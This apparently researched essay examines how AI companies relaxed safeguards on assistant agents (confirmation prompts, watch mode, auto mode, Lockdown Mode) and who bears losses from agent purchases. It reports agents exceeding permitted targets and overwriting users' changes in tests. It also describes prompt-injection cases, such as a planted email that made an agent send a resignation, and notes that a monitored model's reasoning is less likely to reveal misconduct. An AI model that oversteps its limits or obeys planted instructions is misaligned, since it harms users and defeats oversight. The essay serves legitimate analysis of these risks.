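- The terminal could use the network only to download images, certain datasets and related information.
- On sensitive sites, such as a bank or mailbox, a "watch mode" kept from Operator paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of them.

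The test results help explain the caution. The agent asked for confirmation before 91 percent of the relevant actions, which OpenAI called an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked before every financial transaction and 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. In the hardest data theft test, which required the agent to fetch sensitive information before leaking it, the model resisted 67 percent of attacks, compared with 75 percent for the latest version of Operator. The new agent also refused 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with Operator's 98 percent. The data theft tests covered the model without its surrounding filters, so fewer attacks would have succeeded against the whole product. Even so, OpenAI was giving more tools to a model that was in some ways easier to misdirect.

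Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) moved the agent from a remote browser into the user's own, where it could act on sites the user was already signed in to. OpenAI kept the pause on sites such as banks, and barred the agent from downloading files or reaching other programs on the computer. AIBars' *OpenAI Officially Launches Atlas Browser* adds that the agent couldn't use ChatGPT's memories or saved passwords. OpenAI cited the July system card and thousands of hours of simulated attacks as evidence of safety, but the announcement gave no new success rates and warned that the safeguards would not stop every attack. Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent at all times, though OpenAI's security chief published a fuller explanation the next day.

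OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a model the company trained to attack its own agent. The model could try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning and improve the attack before using it. In one case, the agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks and gave the new version to every Atlas user, but published no success rates from before or after. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

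OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent signed out where possible, give it narrow instructions and review confirmation requests carefully. Careful review requires the kind of attention that Anthropic's paid testers mostly failed to give.

The larger changes came in 2026. In March, OpenAI stopped training a single confirmation rule into the model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The model now follows a written policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that outside developers can adjust. OpenAI can therefore tighten the rules quickly if something goes wrong, and developers can cut confirmation prompts that annoy their customers. The system could also have let users require more confirmations, but OpenAI didn't launch that option.

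In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented team agents that keep working while users are away, roughly the opposite of watch mode. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, which can run for hours, carry out scheduled tasks unattended and, on a desktop, use the user's files and programs. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had barred the agent in its Atlas browser from those files. Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI then moved Atlas's agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app and set August 9 as the browser's closing date.

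OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT Work to update a presentation whenever feedback arrives by email. An outsider's email can then start the agent when nobody is watching. OpenAI replaced some of the missing supervision with Auto-review of important actions, and users can still choose when the agent must ask for approval.

The status of the other limits is less clear. The announcement doesn't mention watch mode, which may still apply on some sites. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an independent catalogue, records that memory was off at launch but also lists access to past chats and stored memories. OpenAI probably lifted the memory limit after launch, unless the listed access refers to ChatGPT in general.

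### What the tests showed when the limits came off

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and the model behind it, GPT-5.6, on the same day. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and its earlier *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report how often each model asked for confirmation when it should have.

| Type of action | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 100% | 98% |
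| High-stakes messages | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Other actions that need confirmation | 94% | 94% | 93% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, behaved the same way in ordinary use, a user whose assistant made 50 payments a year could expect one to go through without a confirmation prompt. The small differences between models may be due to chance. The rates measure only how often the agent asks for confirmation, and protection depends just as much on whether the user notices a wrong payment. If users catch half of wrong payments when asked, a fall in the confirmation rate from 100 to 98 percent reduces the share caught from 50 to 49 percent.

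Other results also gave no evidence that GPT-5.6 had become more careful. OpenAI reports that the model rarely went beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, but did so more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently, without the extra cautious instructions it gave earlier models. In difficult test cases, GPT-5.6 avoided overwriting a user's changes 83 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for GPT-5.5, although the two models were equally good at finishing the task without overwriting anything.

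Resistance to prompt injection had not improved steadily. In a test of known attacks through connectors, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8 percent and GPT-5.5 96.3 percent. The GPT-5.4 score may overstate its resistance, because OpenAI took the test attacks from the same data it used for training. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had added results to the GPT-5.6 card. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an agent left to read email, worked more often.

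So OpenAI's reason for loosening the limits was not that the model had become measurably more cautious. The best case for its decision is that Auto-review compensated for the lack of added caution. Tenten, a vendor's blog that summarises OpenAI's later tests, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something unintended in 22.0 percent of cases in a computer-use safety test without Auto-review, and in 4.3 percent with it. If those figures are right, Auto-review prevented about four-fifths of the unintended behaviour. However, they appeared with the next model, about two months after ChatGPT Work's launch.

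That model, GPT-6 Astra, gave OpenAI much stronger evidence. Its rate in the same test was 2.4 percent without Auto-review and 1.8 percent with it, according to Tenten. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the product's safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes monitoring of all Astra's tool use, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct.

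By December 2026, OpenAI's proactive assistant, Dots, could sign in to supported sites with the user's approval, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

OpenAI explained the original restrictions in detail and gave figures for the weaknesses that prompted them. It relaxed the restrictions mostly by launching new products under new names, and never stated in advance what result would justify relaxing them. The European rules on card payments are better because they set in advance the fraud rate at which a firm gains or loses its exemption.

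### A convenient default and a strict option

In February 2026, OpenAI offered some business, education and healthcare customers Lockdown Mode, a stricter version of ChatGPT (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It extended the mode to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode closes routes a hijacked assistant could use to send data out. It limits browsing to saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also limits or turns off images in replies, file downloads, live connectors and the agent. Several of the memory attacks described earlier sent data out through images or web addresses. Lockdown Mode doesn't rely on a model to recognise such an attack.

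Customers who turn this setting on give up a lot, including the agent that could have paid their electricity bill. Company administrators can take a middle course by allowing particular apps and particular actions within them, such as reading from a database without changing it.

OpenAI says the mode is for a small set of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". The announcement doesn't include the number of people who use it. Earlier experience with optional protections isn't encouraging. Few Facebook users changed the setting that exposed their data to friends' apps, and AutoRun infections fell sharply only after Microsoft made its optional fix automatic.

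Low take-up would matter less if the users most at risk turned the mode on. Suppose 1 percent of users do, each of them faces 20 times the risk of an ordinary user, and the mode prevents 90 percent of their losses. Total losses would then fall by about 15 percent. If those users faced only average risk, total losses would fall by 0.9 percent. An executive with a security team will probably hear about the setting, but a small shop owner who connects a mailbox full of invoices may not, and may not think of the shop as a target.

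For everyone else, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on a short list of features. For example, a programmer who gives Codex network access sees the label beside the setting, with an explanation of the risks and of when access is appropriate. This works better than a prompt before every action because the user reads it once, while deciding whether to turn the feature on. But the label doesn't make the setting any less convenient, so a user who wants the feature has little reason to stop.

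OpenAI says it will remove a label once security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but it gives no figure for "sufficiently". A user who sees a label disappear will have to trust that the risk fell, because OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stop calling its features risky.

### Comparing a feature with what people actually do

In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it had judged auto mode by whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and concluded that it was on every measure it had tried. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans used auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers and those who bought access through cloud providers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

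Anthropic gave commercial reasons alongside the safety results. Business customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, and models built for long tasks are more practical if they can run for hours without stopping. Anthropic presumably also benefits when customers can leave its agents running longer. At the same time, it stopped charging subscribers for the computing the reviewer uses, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode.

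Comparing a feature with users' real behaviour is sensible, because prompts don't protect users who don't read them. But the company that measures users' inattention also designed the prompts that helped cause it. If a product shows dozens of needless prompts, its users will do badly in a test and almost any replacement will look good. A fairer test would compare the feature with the best prompts the company could design, shown only for actions that need them.

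Anthropic already does some of this through the approval of whole plans, described earlier. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company also trains Claude to stop when a task is ambiguous. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. An agent that can tell when to ask would strengthen the human side of the comparison.

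On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. It said it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products. But the published data cover only Claude Code, where users review shell commands that are hard to judge. Users of other Claude apps may instead have to decide whether to send an email to a named person. People did much better in Yan's experiment, where the requests were in plain language, so the average user may review requests better in these apps than in Claude Code. The announcement doesn't show how many harmful emails or calendar changes the AI reviewer would catch.

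Customers' experience is also hard to interpret. At Gusto, which adopted auto mode because its engineers were starting to bypass permission checks, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the reviewer is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But most of those blocks could be mistakes. At the 0.4 percent false positive rate Anthropic measured in March, an agent that did nothing wrong would have at least one action blocked in about 10 percent of sessions if each session contained 26 actions.

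### Limiting the damage before reducing supervision

The remaining rule is to limit the damage an agent can do and then interrupt the user less. Anthropic's virtual machine for office work and OpenAI's sandbox for Codex both follow this rule. Google and Microsoft described similar plans in late 2025.

Google described its design for an agent in the Chrome browser in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). For each task, Chrome sorts sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type, so an instruction planted on a shop's page can't easily send the agent to an unrelated site. A second model checks each planned action against the user's request without seeing the web page's text, much as auto mode does. Google kept confirmation prompts for purchases, payments, messages, sign-ins with a saved password, and visits to sensitive sites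 such as banks.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) covers agents that use programs and files on a personal computer. Windows gives the agent a separate desktop and its own account, with fewer powers than the user's. In the preview, Microsoft left the feature off until the user turned it on. The agent could then reach a few standard folders, including Documents and Downloads, and needed permission to reach others. This keeps the agent out of system files but still gives it access to private ones, such as the tax returns many people keep in Documents.

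All four companies combine fixed limits with some human approval, but the limits differ. Anthropic's office product and Microsoft restrict folders, Google restricts websites, and ChatGPT Work relies more on Auto-review and on settings chosen by the user or an administrator. None of these limits would reliably catch a fake electricity bill, because the assistant needs access to both the mailbox and the bank. Google's prompt before payment would give the customer a chance to catch it.

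### What the companies leave out

The launch documents contain many test scores but hardly any information about harm. They don't give the number of users who have lost money or data through an agent, the total loss, or the number of successful attacks per million actions in ordinary use. British payment firms, by contrast, supplied enough data to show how often a payment was a scam.

A laboratory success rate can't replace these figures. Suppose 5 percent of prompt injections succeed against an agent. If one task in 100,000 contains an attack, an attack succeeds in one task in two million. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, one succeeds in every 20,000 tasks. The harm is a hundred times greater in the second case, even though the laboratory success rate is the same.

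Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI withheld details of the attacks its testers found to avoid helping future attackers. That justifies withholding the methods, but not a yearly total of victims. A better reason for not publishing the total is that it may be hard to count, since a user whose files an agent leaked may never find out. For the same reason, the AI Agent Index's entry of "None found" under known incidents for ChatGPT agent is weak evidence that there were none.

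Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that companies test their own systems by their own methods without independent verification. It has since commissioned outside tests of auto mode, but a company that pays for a test can still choose what to publish. Anthropic suggests that a standards body such as the US government's NIST could work with industry groups to maintain shared benchmarks.

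Outsiders also learn little about features that companies decided not to release. The stricter confirmation settings that OpenAI chose not to offer are a rare visible example, and regional delays provide a few more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) record that an agent able to operate Windows programs was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch. The entry doesn't give a reason, which could have been local law, security or the order of the rollout. Without knowing what companies held back and why, outsiders can't easily judge how often safety outweighs convenience in these decisions.

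### Commercial pressure and the risk of driving users away

Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation* (2026) linked the product to intensifying competition to sell AI tools for work. OpenAI advertises that its own finance team closes the monthly accounts in hours instead of days. A company that required watch mode would find it hard to sell an agent meant to work overnight.

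The companies reply that users frustrated by permission prompts turn their protections off. This seems to be getting more common. In June 2026, the share of Claude Code users who had written their own rules to let commands run without a permission prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The reply works well for confirmation prompts. It is weaker as a defence of new powers, such as access to local files or signed-in websites, because the evidence is about people who switched off prompts in a product they kept using. To justify a looser product this way, a company would need to know how many customers would leave a stricter one for a riskier rival. Suppose the expected loss per user is $1 with the strict version, $1.50 with the looser version and $3 with the rival. Loosening reduces the total expected loss only if more than a quarter of users would otherwise leave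 for the rival. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimates that share in its launch announcements.

This argument could also justify loosening limits indefinitely. If one company loosens its limits because customers might leave for a looser competitor, its competitors can then do the same for the same reason. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of this pressure, as compulsory refunds did for British banks.

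### What regulators have asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in a probe that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

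The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It could act against a company that promised more protection than it delivered, or that exposed users to a serious risk they couldn't reasonably avoid. Zoom, which the agency brought a case against, had also removed a confirmation prompt for convenience. But the agency has not announced any finding against Anthropic or OpenAI, and its requests cover much more than confirmation prompts and default settings.

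Records of safety incidents could provide some of the missing figures on harm, but the public may not see them because the FTC normally keeps subpoenaed documents confidential during an investigation. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

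## How far this record applies to AI assistants

Banks, lenders and software companies were removing steps long before AI companies did. The argument that AI companies should learn from them runs as follows:

1. Removing a step leads to abuse when the step was also stopping attackers.
2. Companies put the step back late when other people bear the losses.
3. Selective friction restores much of the lost safety at little cost to honest users.
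4. AI assistants resemble the earlier products in the ways that matter here.
5. AI companies should therefore expect the same course of events, and should act before the losses mount.

Each of these claims can be disputed. Purchases by AI agents are a useful test, because an agent with a credit card is both an assistant and a payment product.

### Famous failures and forgotten successes

People remember AutoRun, the pandemic loans and Instagram's recovery tool because they went wrong. Hardly anyone investigates when removing a security step causes no trouble. Suppose companies removed 200 security steps over 20 years and ten of those removals led to serious abuse. A list of well-known cases would include most of the ten and perhaps two or three of the other 190, such as passkeys and contactless cards. Anyone relying on that list would badly overestimate the danger of removing the next step.

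The record can't show how often removing a step goes wrong. But the opening premise is only about steps that were stopping attackers, and comparisons within a single case are better evidence for it. The hackers who exploited Instagram's recovery tool took over accounts without a second factor and failed against accounts that had one. Square and Intuit lent online in the same program as other fintechs and had among the lowest rates of suspicious loans. Selecting famous failures wouldn't produce these differences, although people who turn on a second factor may also be more careful in other ways.

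A company still has to find out which steps stop attackers. It could remove a step for a random 1 percent of users and see whether abuse rises, but attackers take time to notice a gap. Suspicious lending by fintechs was much higher in the pandemic program's second year, so a trial of a few weeks would have greatly underestimated the abuse.

The claim that companies restore steps late has clear exceptions, including Zoom's web server. AI companies can also fix problems faster than Microsoft could, since much of their software runs on their own servers. OpenAI took 81 days to fix the memory attack that Radware reported, while Microsoft took 22 months to update older versions of Windows automatically. But Radware had told OpenAI exactly what was wrong, and Tenable reported a flaw in December 2024 that it still listed as unpatched.

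Who bears the loss seems to affect when companies add safeguards. British banks added checks when they had to pay refunds. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives another example from the switch to chip cards. The card industry assigned certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted the chip, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade.

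### What changes when the customer uses an assistant

An outsider can hijack an AI assistant with a paragraph of text, whereas a payment button does the same thing regardless of the text around it. This weakens the case for selective friction, because several of its best examples, such as Instagram's second factor, check who is making the request. A hijacked assistant passes these checks because it works from the customer's own account with the customer's permission.

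Checks on the action still work. For example, a hold on the first payment to a new recipient slows both an outsider who has hijacked the agent and one who has deceived the customer. Such checks inconvenience honest users somewhat more than login checks did, since honest people also pay new recipients. Selective friction is therefore still possible for assistants, but the trade-off is probably worse than it was for logins.

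The harm can also be harder to undo. A bank can refund £5,000 and leave the victim roughly where they started, but nobody can recall a leaked medical record. That is a reason to act earlier than the banks did. The British remedy is also harder to copy, because a leaked record doesn't come with an amount to refund.

Unlike British payment firms, AI companies don't publish how often their products lead to losses. Until they do, a regulator can't apply anything like the European card exemption, which depends on a measured fraud rate.

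AI companies have one advantage over banks, which is that an AI reviewer can examine every action an agent takes. No bank clerk could do that, and the software that banks run on every payment generally has no information about what the customer wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An AI reviewer can read the shopper's request and detect that a $400 payment is unrelated to it.

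Every copy of an AI reviewer has much the same blind spots. Suppose a scammer targets 10,000 customers, each of whom has a one in five chance of spotting the scam. About 8,000 payments go through. Suppose an AI reviewer then replaces the customers and catches nine scam designs in ten, but misses the tenth every time. A scammer with one design gets an average of 1,000 payments through. A scammer who can test ten unrelated designs on a spare account has a 65 percent chance of finding one that works, which raises the average to about 6,500. With 16 designs, the reviewer does slightly worse than the customers did. The reviewer's advantage over the customers depends on how quickly the company notices the testing.

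So assistants resemble the earlier products closely enough to justify the warning, but not closely enough to predict the size of the losses.

### Agent purchases so far

OpenAI's first attempt at agent purchases was Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. Vaughn, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that it launched on September 29, 2025, with Etsy as its first partner, and was gone by March 4, 2026. It used a protocol that OpenAI built with the payments company Stripe. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) explains that Stripe issued a token limited to the payment the buyer had authorised, so ChatGPT never received the real card details. Retail Systems' *OpenAI expands e-commerce search tool following Instant Checkout suspension* reports that OpenAI then repurposed the protocol to help people find products.

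The second attempt, on November 13, 2026, was OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay by card and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It is available first to US subscribers on the Pro plan, through OpenAI's assistant, Dots. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the customer sets up a card once, then checks each order's contents, price and payment card and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The wallet keeps a record of the approval. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so a hijacked agent has no real card number to leak.

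This strict confirmation prompt may work better than the prompts in coding agents because it would appear less often and use plain language. Someone who buys 100 things a year would see about two prompts a week, while a programmer can see dozens in one task.

The requirement to approve each purchase may not last. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods. The company promises stronger safeguards for that stage, but in the statement Steele quotes, it doesn't say how low the rates of fraud or mistakes would have to be first. Wagman thinks the change is right because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

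Meanwhile, some businesses are adding friction of their own. Constantin reports that United Airlines, Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan all block agents in some way. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 555 merchants with automated visitors that openly identified themselves. The visitors could not read the home page at 18.9 percent of the sites, rising to 43 percent of the 35 travel sites. (The researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants.)

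This could be an example of companies acting early because they expect to bear losses from disputed purchases. But a shop may also block agents to keep customers looking at its own pages and advertisements. Courts haven't settled whether shops are allowed to block agents. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent.

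The blocks are also a crude form of friction, since they stop honest customers' agents along with bad ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports that OpenAI is asking shops to recognise signed requests from its agents. A signature helps a shop tell a known company's agent from an anonymous bot, but not from a hijacked agent whose requests carry the same valid signature.

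### How a protocol records the customer's permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, is designed for purchases that go ahead while the customer is away. It relies on *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the customer has authorised. One mandate covers the goods and another covers the payment. Suppose a customer wants a certain pair of headphones for no more than $450. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would proceed like this:

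1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates that state the limits, such as the product and the maximum price.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows the limits to the customer, who approves them. The signed mandates name this agent's digital key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The customer leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final offer.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that offer. Each contains a code computed from the offer, which would no longer match if anyone changed the price or the goods.
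5. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the goods against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

If the customer stays, they see the final cart and approve it directly, much as in ChatGPT Wallet.

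The scheme makes it hard to alter an order after approval or to charge for it twice. It is weaker when the shop itself is fraudulent, because the shop is supposed to check the goods against the customer's limits, and a fake shop will skip that check. The customer then depends on the limits that the payment side enforces, such as the maximum price.

The signatures also can't show that the agent chose well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of AP2, which gave strong guarantees about what the agent executes but didn't constrain how it decides. A planted product description might persuade the agent that a criminal's shop is the best place to buy the headphones. The agent would then sign a valid order for $449, and every check on the price would pass. The limit would still stop the criminal from taking $4,000.

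*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the current version of AP2 and lists 48 threats, eight of them rated high risk. One of the eight, planting misleading information before anyone signs, scored 7.2 out of 10. The score combines the severity of the attack with how much the agent's independence amplifies it, so it does not measure how often the attack would happen. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats on a test system they built themselves, because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2.

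Others found little use of it either. Google gave AP2 to an industry body, the FIDO Alliance, in April 2026. As of July 28, the web-auditing company Lumar had found no verified use of it by outside companies in live products. The card networks were also at an early stage. In April, Visa was still helping banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* describes consumer interest as lukewarm but growing.

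Both AutoRun and Facebook's sharing of friends' data became hard to withdraw once other companies had built products on them. Even if a market this small doesn't need more safeguards yet, limits on agent purchases will probably never be easier to set than now, while few shops or customers depend on looser rules.

### A $400 purchase from a fake shop

The table shows who would probably bear the loss if the agent bought the headphones for $400 from a fraudulent shop that sent nothing. For comparison, it also covers an honest shop that delivers what the agent ordered, when the agent ordered the wrong thing. ChatGPT Wallet accepts only cards, so the other rows apply to agents that pay in other ways.

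| Payment method | The fake shop sends nothing | An honest shop delivers the agent's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The shop, or usually its bank if the shop has vanished | Unsettled; the customer if the shop refuses a return and no other promise applies |
| Instant transfer, US | Probably the customer | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
| Instant transfer, UK | The two banks, apart from up to £100 | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
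| Stored balance | The wallet company or the shop if buyer protection applies, otherwise probably the customer | Depends on the wallet company's terms |

With a credit card, it hardly matters that an agent chose the shop. The customer complains that nothing arrived, and the shop has to answer with evidence. TinyFish's *The dispute file is the spec* lists what Visa accepts in such disputes, including proof of delivery to a verified address. A fake shop has no such evidence, so the customer should get the $400 back. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's existing protections, and those protections were designed for this kind of loss. A debit card gives the customer different grounds for a dispute, as PYMNTS notes, and in the US the customer may have to rely more on the card network's rules than on the law.

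A cleverer criminal would mail a $5 pair of headphones and keep the tracking number. The customer would then have to show what the shop had promised. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that, before a purchase, only the agent kept a record of the terms it had seen. A signed offer of the kind AP2 requires would help if the shop had described the goods precisely.

An instant transfer gives American customers much less protection. US rules, known as Regulation E, generally give a bank ten business days to make a preliminary decision on an unauthorised or mistaken transfer and 45 days to make a final one, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). But the customer told the agent to buy headphones, and the money went to the account the agent intended, so a bank would probably say the customer authorised the payment, as banks do when a scammer tricks a person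 into sending money.

If the headphones cost £300 in Britain, each bank would normally pay £150, or £100 if the customer's bank deducted the maximum £100 from the refund. The British rule was written with deceived customers in mind, so a bank might dispute a claim in which the scammer deceived only the agent.

A stored balance is money kept with a wallet company such as PayPal. Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT* describes a plan to let customers pay in ChatGPT from a PayPal balance, a bank account or a card, with PayPal's buyer protection. The plan was tied to Instant Checkout, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Under PayPal's buyer protection, PayPal would refund the $400 and try to recover it from the shop. The customer would rely mainly on PayPal's own terms.

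Hijacking makes it harder to decide whether a payment was authorised. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send $400 to a stranger when the customer had asked only for a price comparison, the customer can fairly say that they never authorised a payment. The bank can reply that the customer gave the agent access to the account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* observes that Regulation E and existing fraud controls weren't designed for agents that make payments. A mandate setting out the agent's limits would help the customer if the payment exceeded them and the bank if it didn't.

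### Who pays when the agent chooses badly

The law is least settled when nobody has committed fraud. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The customer authorised the spending, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," Wagman writes. No rule establishes whether the customer, the AI company, the merchant or a payment firm should bear such a loss.

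*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes a more relaxed view, arguing that the systems behind online shopping act as a second barrier against an agent's mistakes, since a purchase beyond the customer's credit limit would fail. That barrier would stop very large mistakes, but someone with a $5,000 credit limit could lose $400 twelve times before it had any effect.

AP2's mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification puts dispute resolution outside its scope. The card networks seem to be taking different approaches. According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, Visa's rules for agent payments require cardholders to acknowledge their responsibility, and neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category specifically for agents. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover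 mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network.

The American Express promise gives the network a reason to be careful about which agents it registers. The AI company is usually best placed to improve the agent's choices, but the promise gives it a reason to do so only if American Express can recover the money or remove a careless agent from the register. Like a British bank that pays only half of a refund, an AI company that bears little of the loss may skip a worthwhile check.

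The pandemic lenders had more reason to tolerate bad loans than OpenAI does to tolerate bad purchases, because OpenAI currently takes no cut of purchases. Its reputation also suffers when an agent wastes a customer's money. But Wagman writes that under OpenAI's current terms, merchants handle delivery and returns, and customers dispute charges through their card. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but no rule yet requires this.
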